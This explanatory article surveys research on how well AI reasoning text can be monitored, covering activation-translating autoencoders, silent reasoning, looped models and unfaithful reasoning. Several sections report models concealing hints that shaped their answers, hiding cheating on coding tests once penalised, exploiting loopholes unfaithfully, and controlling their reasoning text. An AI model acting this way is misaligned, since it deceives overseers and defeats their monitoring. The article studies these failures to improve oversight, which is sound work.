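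Denamganaï tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the internal states, could detect this, but the translator's descriptions never mentioned the hint. "The hint caused this answer" is easy to write, so the translator failed for some reason other than a lack of words. In Bazzani and Mossing's own hint test, better NLAs didn't help. They suggest that the states may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Running a probe on the same states is a good way to find out which explanation is right.

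### Guessing from context

The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so its description may include things that the state doesn't contain. It might recover only the topic of the text from the state, then fill in plausible thoughts about that topic and present them as if they came from the state too. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested older tools of this kind and found that, on some tasks, their descriptions added nothing to what the verbalizer could get from the input text.

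NLAs do more than guess from the text in at least some cases. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Three such models, each with a different secret word, read the same text, and the NLA gave a different answer for each. A verbalizer that was only guessing from the text would have given the same answer each time.

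Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B could judge an essay writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the essay. The same was true of a book's period and a blogger's age. The descriptions contained information that the small model had encoded but couldn't readily report. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen at these judgements from the text alone, so the information could be put into words.

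A verbalizer copied from the model under study may also share its vocabulary. It might describe a state behind "vantage illusions" as just "vantage illusions". The reconstructor, another copy, could rebuild the state very well from that description, even though it wouldn't help a human reader understand the phrase. Any test on odd text therefore needs someone else to rewrite the descriptions in plain words before the reconstructor receives them.

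### The state of the method in December 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that models will do more of their thinking outside their reasoning text, so people will need to inspect internal states directly.

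Translating internal states into text has become one of the more practical ways to do that. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. That fits the published results. In one test, an AI investigator had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately corrupted model without access to the model's training data. NLAs raised its success rate from under 3 per cent to between 12 and 15 per cent, but it still failed most of the time.

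Another limit is that an NLA generates hundreds of tokens about every token it examines, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging the states of neighbouring tokens. This helped them detect when a model was making up facts throughout a passage, but made it harder to find a secret word that was visible at only a few positions.

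They also made descriptions more accurate by giving the verbalizer states from many layers and by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded claims another model judged true. When they used that reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. A verbalizer trained to avoid false claims could therefore make ordinary content look hard to put into words.

Lindsey is concerned with thoughts that a model doesn't write down. Research with NLAs hasn't yet shown whether any of those thoughts are also hard to put into words.

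### Matching opaque and clear passages

The most direct experiment would compare the internal states behind opaque text with those behind clear text on the same problem. If the strange words stand for concepts that English lacks, plain descriptions should do a worse job of reconstructing the states behind them. No published study appears to have made this comparison. It could work as follows:

1. Let a model start many solutions to the same problem. Choose pairs of passages, one opaque and one clear, that come from the same stage of the solution and lead to a correct answer. Several people should agree on which passage is opaque.
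2. Train the NLA on equal amounts of both kinds of text, and test it on problems it hasn't seen. An NLA trained mostly on web pages would do badly on strange reasoning just because it was unfamiliar.
3. Describe states from both passages. Have a separate writer put the descriptions into plain words, without copying any of the odd vocabulary, and give the results to the reconstructor.
4. Repeat this with limits of 100 and 400 tokens.
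5. Train a second NLA with no requirement to be readable, so that it can use tokens in any way it likes.

The unreadable NLA is meant to separate the limits of plain English from other causes of a low score. If it also fails to reconstruct the opaque states, they may be noisy or the translator may be weak. If it succeeds where plain English fails, the limits of English become a more likely explanation. It would probably do a little better on clear passages too, because it doesn't have to use tokens on grammar, so its advantage would need to be much larger on the opaque passages to suggest that English is the problem.

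Suppose that descriptions of the clear passages reach an FVE of 0.60 with 100 plain tokens, 0.70 with 400 plain tokens and 0.72 with 400 unrestricted tokens. These invented scores for the opaque passages would then point to different explanations:

| Likely explanation | 100 plain tokens | 400 plain tokens | 400 unrestricted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary content behind odd words | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
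| Shorthand, with more content per token | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Representation gap | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Noise or a weak translator | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

FVE can mislead in this comparison because it depends on how much the states vary. If the mean squared error is 0.15 for both kinds of passage, but the variance is 0.6 for the clear ones and 0.4 for the opaque ones, the FVE will be 0.75 for the clear passages and 0.63 for the opaque ones. The opaque text would look harder to translate, even though the descriptions were equally close to the original states. Researchers should therefore report both the error and the FVE. They should also count each problem as one observation, since tokens from the same solution aren't independent.

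The scores would still not show whether the description captured what the model was using. Testing that requires steering, as in the rhyme experiment. In the card puzzle, for example, researchers could edit a description from "all three cells are full" to "one cell is empty" and steer the model with the difference. If the model then tried to put a card in the empty cell, the plain description had captured something that guided its play. Researchers would need to run the same test on the clear passages, because steering often fails on ordinary text too. If plain descriptions steered the model equally well in both kinds of passage, that would be strong evidence against a representation gap. A gap would be more likely if they worked only in the clear passages, especially if the unreadable NLA could steer the model in both.

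Other tools could check the results. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests an NLA that can describe the difference between two internal states, so it could be applied directly to a matched pair. The "J++ lens", released in October in *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), uses a simple calculation to read out the concepts that a model represents at a given layer. It is less likely to invent a story because it doesn't need a second model to write prose about those concepts. But its readout consists of tokens, so it too would struggle to show a concept that has no word.

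Anthropic is in the best position to run the experiment because it has Mythos 5's weights and raw reasoning and already uses NLAs on its own models. The card puzzles, where Mythos 5's text went from clear to incomprehensible, would be good material. The later stages may also be harder, so researchers would have to generate clear and opaque versions of the same stage.

Outsiders could start with a small model that reasons in a known code, like the one Liu and colleagues trained. A good NLA should translate that model's internal states into ordinary arithmetic. If the NLA can't translate a code that researchers already understand, its failure to translate "marinade" would mean very little.

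## How much a model works out without writing it down

A model whose internal concepts are hard to put into words could write strange words, or it could skip the writing and go straight to the result. In the second case, the text would be clear but incomplete, because a step would be missing. Emmons and colleagues treat reasoning in illegible or encoded text and reasoning without any text as parts of the same danger for monitoring.

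Researchers measure unwritten reasoning in two ways. They can forbid reasoning text and see which problems the model can still solve, or they can let it write freely and check which necessary steps it leaves out in practice. The results can differ because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write every step when allowed to.

### Answering with no working

In the first kind of test, researchers give a model problems with checkable answers, switch off its reasoning and let it write only the answer. They discard any response that includes working. They also have to control for filler tokens, because some models solve more problems when they can calculate over these meaningless tokens.

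The resulting accuracy depends on how hard the problems were, so researchers often convert it into a time horizon. They estimate how long each problem would take a skilled person, then find the time at which the model's success rate falls to a fixed level, such as one half. One common curve for this is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b},$$

where $t$ is the person's time, $h$ is the horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. If $b$ is 1, a model with a horizon of 6 minutes solves 38 per cent of the problems that take a person 10 minutes. A model with a horizon of 40 minutes solves 80 per cent of them.

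The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, also uses human solving time to express difficulty. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mainly reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site ifeng gives the figures: without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. The technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the properties are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

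The jump from 6 to 40 minutes doesn't mean that Astra takes nearly seven times as many hidden steps, because these times describe the problems, not the model's work. A student may spend half an hour on approaches that fail, while a model may recognise the right approach at once because it saw similar problems in training.

Memorization could also have raised the score. If the test problems or close copies were in the training data, the model could be recalling answers it appears to work out. AISI raised this possibility about its earlier estimate for Astra, from a short period of testing before the model's release. *astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong commentary on OpenAI's safety report, puts that estimate at about 30 minutes and says general progress alone should have produced 5 to 9 minutes. Outsiders can't easily check for memorization, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version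 of Astra with reasoning switched off. OpenAI or AISI could test for it by writing new problems of the same difficulty and seeing whether the horizon drops.

### Better prediction, better silent reasoning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on model-written text affect a model's ability to reason without text and to control what its reasoning text contains. The researchers use these two abilities as stand-ins for monitorability, though they call them imperfect.

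They found that silent reasoning improves as a model's perplexity after pretraining falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

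A likely reason for the link is that people often write down results without showing how they got them. Suppose a web page contains "23 × 14 = 322" with no intermediate steps. To give "322" a high probability, the model has to do the multiplication inside its layers. The same goes for the last line of a proof that skips the algebra, or a detective's accusation at the end of a story. Pretraining therefore rewards reasoning that isn't written down, even though nobody designs it to.

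draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity do better without written reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish the two figures together. A correlation across released models can't isolate the effect of perplexity, because newer models also differ in size, data and later training. But a developer that wants a more capable model will usually try to lower perplexity anyway. If the relationship holds, silent reasoning will keep growing even if nobody changes the architecture or rewards a model for writing less.

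By contrast, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning text. Researchers test this control by giving a model an instruction about its reasoning, such as not to mention a certain word, and counting how often it complies while answering a hard question. When the reasoning text was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, an OpenAI paper from March had found that reinforcement learning reduced this control. The effect may therefore depend on the details of the training.

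The trend extends beyond OpenAI, but it isn't steady. In tests that AISI ran for Anthropic, Mythos 5 followed such instructions 64 per cent of the time, Mythos Preview 78 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 only 30 per cent. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. AISI found that recent models still struggle to keep something out of a text of tens of thousands of words. It has no figures on how often models leave something out without being told to.

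A model that leaves out a word on request, such as "theorem", must be able to recognise the word to avoid it, so the omission isn't a sign of a representation gap. The model may also write out all its reasoning and just use a synonym, so high control doesn't by itself show that any reasoning went unwritten.

### Whether the needed step appears in the text

Guan and colleagues designed an evaluation for the second kind of test. It uses math and physics questions with only a few known ways to solve them. They assume that a model that answers correctly must have used one of those ways, so an observer knows what the reasoning text should contain.

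For example, take the invented question of what remainder $3^{100}$ leaves when divided by 101. One route is Fermat's little theorem, which says that if $p$ is prime and doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$. Another is to square 3 repeatedly and keep track of the remainders. Three models might write:

> 101 prime, Fermat ⇒ 1.

> Squaring repeatedly gives remainders 9, 81, 97, 16, 54, 88. Then 88 × 54 × 81 leaves 1.

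> The remainder is 1.

The first two texts would pass because each contains a known route. The first is terse, but the test checks only whether the step is there. The third would fail, although its answer is right.

The score is the share of correct answers whose reasoning text contains a known route to the answer. If a model answers 80 questions correctly and 72 of those texts contain a known route, it scores 90 per cent. The score leaves out wrong answers because a model that never found the route can't be expected to write it down.

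Anthropic ran this evaluation on Mythos 5 and several earlier Claude models, using questions from the AIME math competition and the physics part of GPQA. Each model answered every question five times at each of several effort levels, and an LLM judge looked for the relevant theorem in the reasoning. Anthropic considered the average length of the text when comparing scores, since a longer text has more chances to mention the theorem. Mythos 5 scored about as well as the earlier models.

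Mythos 5 wrote denser reasoning with more jargon than its predecessors did, but on these questions it named the key step about as often. This fits the explanation that the model was using shorthand better than the explanation that its text became denser because it could no longer put as many of the important steps into words.

But the test can detect only steps that people already know, and nearly all of those have names, so it would be a poor way to find a concept that English lacks. Naming a theorem is also a weak standard, because a text can mention Fermat and still leave out how the model worked out that the theorem applied. And exam questions are much shorter than the card puzzles in which Mythos 5's text became hard to follow.

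Anthropic had a particular reason to check, because technical errors had led it to train on the reasoning text itself in a small fraction of Mythos 5's training episodes. This might have taught the model to write reasoning that looked good. Based on this evaluation and its other tests, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models and about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier.

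### Looping through the same layers

Ordinary models use a fixed number of layers to work things out without writing them down. Developers can let a model do more of this unwritten computation by adding layers, which makes it larger, or by running some of its layers more than once. The second method is called recurrent depth, and models that use it are often called looped models.

A typical looped model produces one token as follows:

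1. The first few layers turn the text so far into internal states, as in any transformer.
2. A middle block of layers processes those states.
3. The output of the block goes back in at the start of the same block. The weights don't change, but the states do, so each pass can build on the one before.
4. After a set number of passes, the last few layers turn the result into scores for the next token.
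5. The program draws a token, which goes in at the bottom as usual.

If $P$ stands for the first layers, $R$ for the middle block, $C$ for the last layers and $r$ for the number of passes, then one common version is

$$s_0 = P(\text{text}), \qquad s_i = R(s_{i-1}, s_0) \;\text{ for } i = 1,\ldots,r, \qquad \text{scores} = C(s_r).$$

Suppose $P$ has 10 layers, $R$ has 20 and $C$ has 10. With one pass through $R$, each token goes through 40 layers. With four passes it goes through 10 + 80 + 10, or 100, and with sixteen it goes through 340. The model has the weights of a 40-layer model in every case.

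A looped model of this kind still needs text for long calculations. In the usual design, a token on its second pass can use the states that earlier tokens had at the same stage, but not the results of their later passes. A result from the final pass can reach the bottom of the model only as a written token. Looping allows more serial steps between two written words, but their number is still limited. A design in which the first pass could use the finished states of earlier tokens would remove that limit.

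Continuous-thought models do remove it. In Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, the model can skip drawing a token and feed its top vector straight back in at the bottom as the next input. If $h_t$ is the top vector at position $t$, the next input is

$$x_{t+1} = \text{vector of the drawn token} \quad \text{(ordinary model)}, \qquad x_{t+1} = h_t \quad \text{(continuous thought)}.$$

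Five such steps in a 40-layer model allow about 200 layers of serial work without writing a word. The name Coconut is short for "chain of continuous thought".

| Design | What re-enters at the bottom | Serial work between written words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | The written token | One pass through the layers |
| Recurrent depth | The written token | One pass, with some layers repeated a set number of times |
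| Continuous thought | A vector | Another full pass for every vector fed back |

The steps a model doesn't write down can have ordinary content. The Coconut researchers first trained a model on solutions with written steps, then replaced the first step with vectors, then the first two, and so on. The vectors only had to help the model predict what came next, so they could have encoded something other than the sentences they replaced. But people had already put a solution to each problem into words, so the model's use of vectors was no evidence that the problem couldn't be solved in words.

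Extra passes don't necessarily shorten a looped model's written reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests two models from the Ouro family on eight tasks, varying the number of passes. On most tasks, the amount of written reasoning stayed relatively stable. Between four and eight passes, changes in monitorability correlated only weakly with changes in length (0.25), and that correlation could be due to chance. These comparisons vary the number of passes in existing models. A developer who trained a model with many passes and penalised long reasoning might well get one that writes less.

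### What is known about Astra

The news site The Information reported in early September 2026 that Astra uses recurrent depth. TechCrunch described the use as limited, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, were worried mainly about later models. Shlegeris was concerned that OpenAI could now increase the looping massively, and Greenblatt feared a progression towards models that reason almost entirely in vectors.

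OpenAI accepts that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessors but doesn't blame the architecture. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the drop to "a jump in intelligence". *astra is hard to monitor* doubts this because the drop is larger than earlier trends would predict, and suggests recurrent depth and changes in the pretraining data as other possible causes. OpenAI's November study gives some support to both sides, since it found that better pretraining and some architectural changes each improve silent reasoning.

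Jakub Pachocki has said that Astra's hidden serial depth is not substantially larger than GPT-4's. If this is accurate, looping can't explain most of Astra's gain in silent math, because Astra solves far harder problems than GPT-4 with about as many serial steps. It must be using those steps better. Outsiders would need to know the number of layers and passes to check Pachocki's statement.

None of this makes Astra a continuous-thought model. Its written tokens still carry results from the top of the model to the bottom.

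### Unwritten is not the same as inexpressible

Models' growing ability to reason silently shows that their text is incomplete. When Astra answers a 40-minute problem without written working, readers can't see the reasoning behind the answer. That reasoning wasn't necessarily too rich for words, even if the bandwidth argument might suggest that it was. People leave out plenty that they could easily say, as when a practised cook doesn't write down "pick up the knife". Models do the same, and NLAs found suspicions in Claude that it hadn't voiced.

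Asking a model to explain an answer it gave without written working is a weaker check than it seems. A correct explanation shows that some method of reaching the answer can be put into words, but the model may have used a different one. For instance, it might have combined several rough estimates in parallel and then written out a textbook method.

Researchers can learn more about the unwritten steps by looking for intermediate results inside the model. In the linked equations from the filler experiments, where $ab = 51$ and $da = 2ab - 21$, the model needs $da = 81$ before it can work out $3da - 79 = 164$. If a probe finds 81 in the internal states, and changing it to 80 makes the model answer 161, the unwritten step was ordinary arithmetic. If the probe finds nothing, the model may have used an unfamiliar method, or researchers may have probed the wrong place.

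If there is a representation gap, a model should also do better on some problems when it answers silently than when it has to reason in plain words, even with no limit on length. Silent answers alone can't confirm this, so researchers could test both conditions on the same new problems and add a third in which the model can write in any style. If the model did worse only in plain words, that would be much better evidence for a gap than a rising time horizon. The researchers would still have to rule out a simpler cause, such as too little practice at reasoning plainly, by giving the model that practice and testing it again.

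## Why readable reasoning need not be faithful, and the reverse

A clear explanation of an answer may have nothing to do with how the model reached it, and a strange text may record the reasoning accurately. Legibility and faithfulness can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | A model writes out a square root that it really computes | A model follows a hint and gives some other reason for its answer |
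| Illegible | Probably Mythos 5's card-puzzle reasoning, and a small model trained to reason in a known code | Probably o3's repetitive loops, which seem to do nothing |

The evidence for the top row is much better, because researchers can't check a text against a computation until they know what the text means.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, has examples of both faithful and unfaithful readable reasoning. The researchers traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to its next word. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it found it by computing the square root of 64, so its written step was faithful.

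In another problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It can't compute that cosine directly, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally, wrote that the cosine was 0.8, then multiplied by 5 to get 4. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's written working led to the new one. In the square-root problem, the model kept to the correct result whatever the user suggested, though both written solutions look like ordinary arithmetic.

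### Hints that models follow but don't mention

Researchers can look for the same failure in many models without examining their internal states. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes that experiment and repeats it on 12 open models. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
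2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

The score is

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint changed}}.$$

When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases and R1 did so in 39 per cent. The six kinds of hint included a suggestion from the user, an answer in the question's metadata, and information obtained unethically.

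The reasoning was longer, on average, when the model didn't disclose the hint than when it did, so long reasoning that looks careful isn't evidence that it is faithful. This might be because models have to write more to justify an answer they didn't work out, or because hard questions both lengthen the reasoning and make the model more likely to use a hint.

Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded using the hint. The models learned to use it but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. Training that simply rewarded correct answers made models disclose their use of hints a little more often, but the improvement then levelled off.

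Young's results for newer models are better but vary widely. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged hints 39.7 per cent of the time, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, had the highest at 89.9 per cent. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged "consistency" hints 35.5 per cent of the time and suggestions from the user 53.9 per cent.

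These percentages depend heavily on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 changed answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For suggestions from the user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Some answers may also have changed only because any alteration to a prompt can change an uncertain answer, in which case the model had no influence to report.

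A separate keyword count found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence but suppress any mention of it when they answer. They may instead leave it out because short answers to multiple-choice questions don't normally include such details. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually see no mention of the hint.

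Reasoning models seem to be more faithful than models that don't reason before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) finds that they mention such cues significantly more often, and suggests that rewards based on simple rules may encourage this.

There is no comparable figure for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic didn't run tests of this kind on it because the interventions had barely changed the behaviour of other recent Claude models. If a hint rarely changes a model's answer, there are too few cases in which to check whether the model discloses using it.

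Anthropic scored the legibility and faithfulness of Mythos 5's reasoning in about 2,900 simulated sessions. Illegible reasoning was clearly more common than in Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6. Unfaithful reasoning was about as common as in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and much less common than in Sonnet 4.6. Reasoning can therefore become harder to read without becoming less faithful, at least by this measure. But the judge looked for mismatches between the reasoning and what the user saw, so a model that gave the same false account in both places would have scored well.

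### Justifying an answer after choosing it

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports that models also give misleading reasons in more natural settings, where nobody has planted a hint.

One way to detect such justifications is to ask a question both ways round, in separate conversations. Suppose a model answers yes to both "Is the Loire longer than the Elbe?" and "Is the Elbe longer than the Loire?" In the first conversation it gives the Loire 1,050 kilometres and the Elbe 1,000, and in the second it swaps the figures. Each answer is easy to follow. But if the figures keep shifting to support a yes over many repetitions, the model was probably biased towards yes from the start and produced the figures to match.

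Du and colleagues resampled a small Qwen model's solutions to math problems from each step and measured how often it reached the correct answer. With its thinking mode on, the model was more likely than not to reach it from the first step in 61 per cent of responses, compared with 24 per cent with thinking off. They conclude that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began to write.

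That goes further than the measurement allows. Each resampled solution included new reasoning, so a high success rate at the first step may only mean that the model could reliably reason its way to the answer. Testing whether it already had the answer would require making it answer immediately. Du and colleagues cite Boppana and colleagues (2026), who address this more directly and find that models often keep writing long after settling on an answer.

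A model can most easily justify an answer after the fact when it doesn't need the written reasoning to reach that answer. Du and colleagues found that solutions to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one step that substantially changed the outcome, while solutions to easier problems contained such a step less often. Models often don't need written reasoning for multiple-choice questions with hints either, so the rates at which they disclose using those hints may not apply to long proofs or large coding jobs.

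### Adding 36 and 59

The *Biology* study on the Transformer Circuits Thread contains a simpler mismatch, with no hint and no motive to mislead. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, two sets of features worked in parallel:

- One set treated the problem as roughly 36 plus roughly 60 and put the sum near 92.
- The other used a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

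Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The features behind its answer were the same when the researchers asked for this explanation, and none of them corresponded to carrying a 1.

A representation gap can't explain this, because the actual method fits into one sentence of ordinary words: "The total is a little over 90, and 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, so it's 95." Many people do sums in a similar way.

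The researchers offer a different explanation. The model learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its sums were right, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data. Neither process required the explanation to describe the model's own method. Missing self-knowledge and imitation both contribute, since a model that can't observe its own calculation will tend to repeat the textbook account. That account is partly right, because the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5.

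The model may also have some access to its method but give the standard explanation because people usually expect it. Researchers could test this by training a model to describe accurately how it solves some problems, then asking about others that it solves in a different way. If its descriptions changed to match the method, it already had some self-knowledge, and the training only got it to report what it knew. If it said "I estimated and checked the last digit" about every problem, the training had only taught it a new stock explanation.

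The researchers could also alter the calculation itself. In a related experiment, they replaced the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature with "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", and the model's prediction for the year in a citation changed from 1995 to 1998. A similar change while the model adds 36 and 59 should make it answer 98. If it still described carrying a 1, its explanation wouldn't depend on what it had computed.

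The model gave its answer in one word and explained it afterwards, so the explanation can't have affected the answer. Reasoning text comes before the answer and can affect it, so training has at least some tendency to keep the two connected. The case is therefore better evidence about explanations that models are asked to give after answering than about reasoning text in general.

### What would make an illegible text faithful

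Strange text may be an accurate record in an unfamiliar notation. A model that adopts a disguised vocabulary to get past a filter might still write down every step of its reasoning. To establish that an illegible text is faithful, researchers would have to show four things:

1. Readers can decode it. They should work out the meanings from some passages and then apply them to new ones, because it's too easy to invent a meaning that fits a single passage.
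2. The model's internal states contain the decoded content at that point.
3. Changing the content changes what the model does next, in the way the decoding predicts.
4. The text doesn't leave out a major influence on the answer, such as a hint.

Mythos 5's card-puzzle reasoning partly meets the first condition, because most of its notation makes sense under the rules of FreeCell. To test the third condition, Anthropic could change "{6♠ 9♥}+1", which seems to mean that one cell is free, to show all three cells full. The model should then drop any move that needs a free cell. As a comparison, Anthropic could change only the number of skulls, which should make no difference if they are decoration.

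The length of the task also suggests that this text is at least partly faithful, since the model has to write down some intermediate results of a long search through card moves. But the experiments with filler dots showed that text can be necessary for a computation without describing it. Levy and colleagues (2025), whom Du and colleagues cite, suggest treating reasoning text as an "externalized computational state", closer to a calculator's memory than to an explanation for someone else.

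The small model that Liu and colleagues trained to reason in code is an easier case because the researchers wrote the codebook and know what the code means. They would still need to change one coded number at a time and check that the answer changed to match.

### Why rewarding readable reasoning can backfire

If reasoning is hard to read, the obvious remedy is to reward the model for writing it more clearly. But that reward acts on the text, not on the process that produced the answer. Suppose the reward is

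$$R = c + 0.2\,q,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is a readability score from 0 to 1. In this invented example, the model could work in three ways:

| Way of working | Accuracy | Readability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in shorthand | 80% | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| Reasons in plain steps | 78% | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Works silently and writes a plausible derivation | 80% | 1.0 | 1.00 |

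Training would discourage shorthand, as intended, but it would slightly favour the derivation that plays no part in producing the answer. Plain reasoning would earn more reward on a problem too long to solve silently. If the silent method's accuracy fell to 30 per cent, for example, its reward would drop to 0.50. Readability training is therefore most likely to reduce faithfulness on problems the model can solve without writing out its reasoning, and the range of such problems is growing.

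In the best-known demonstration, a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, a penalty for bad intentions in the reasoning taught a model to hide them. The model had to finish some code so that it passed all the tests. Before the penalty, it often cheated and wrote about it openly enough that an older model, GPT-4o, could catch it by reading the reasoning.

That penalty targeted the content of the model's writing rather than its clarity. A reward for readability alone gives a model less reason to hide anything, and no experiment described here tests whether such a reward has the same effect. But readability is hard to judge separately from acceptability, since a judge may give a lower score to a text that is clear but alarming.

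Pressure on the text can also be indirect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained models in a coding environment with known loopholes, and the models learned to use the loopholes despite being told not to. The model's reasoning became unfaithful in a run that penalized it for drifting away from its original word probabilities, but remained faithful in a run without the penalty. This is possibly because the original model would rarely have written "I'll exploit the loophole", so the penalty discouraged the trained model from admitting what it was doing. The researchers call the work preliminary, and two runs are too few to establish that the penalty was the cause. But developers commonly use this penalty, and it can help keep a model's language looking normal.

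Rewards that act more on the process may avoid the problem. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes training meant to make the information behind an answer pass through the reasoning text instead of going straight from the prompt to the answer. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone raised legibility scores by an average of 1.5 points, while training for correct answers alone lowered them by 2.1. These changes are small, and a language model did the scoring. They also show only that more faithful reasoning can be easier to read, so training for readability could still make reasoning less faithful.

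### Accidental training on reasoning text

Anthropic and OpenAI have both trained on reasoning text by mistake. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview and later with Mythos 5. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the Mythos Preview error affected around 8 per cent of training episodes and was at least the second separate incident at the company.

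Mythos 5's text got harder to read, so the model evidently didn't learn from the accident to polish its reasoning in general. It could still have learned to leave out particular things, though Anthropic's other tests found no clear sign of that. The UK AI Security Institute was less optimistic, and expected Mythos 5 to be harder to monitor than any other Anthropic model. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the choice of tasks and monitors.

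OpenAI discovered a similar error in the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found that showing graders the reasoning had no measurable effect on their scores, and that a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely, and said the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the accident had raised.

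The remaining concern is about rare statements. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader handled 1.5 per cent of the training attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 per cent of those, and the grader marked it down each time. That would affect

$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

of all attempts, or 15 in every million. An average measure of monitorability would hardly change. But frontier training runs are so large that this might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, and developers would lose the evidence they most wanted. The reviewer gave a scenario of this general kind a probability of roughly 3 per cent.

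### How far models can control their reasoning

A model can mislead a monitor on purpose only if it can control what it writes while it reasons. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models for this control. Across more than 13,000 tasks, the models followed instructions about their reasoning between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time.

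The models usually seemed to understand their instructions. In one case, OpenAI told GPT-5.2 Thinking not to use the word "XOR" in its reasoning. It used the word several times, then wrote that it had broken the rule. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in a small Olmo model during reinforcement learning on math. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly.

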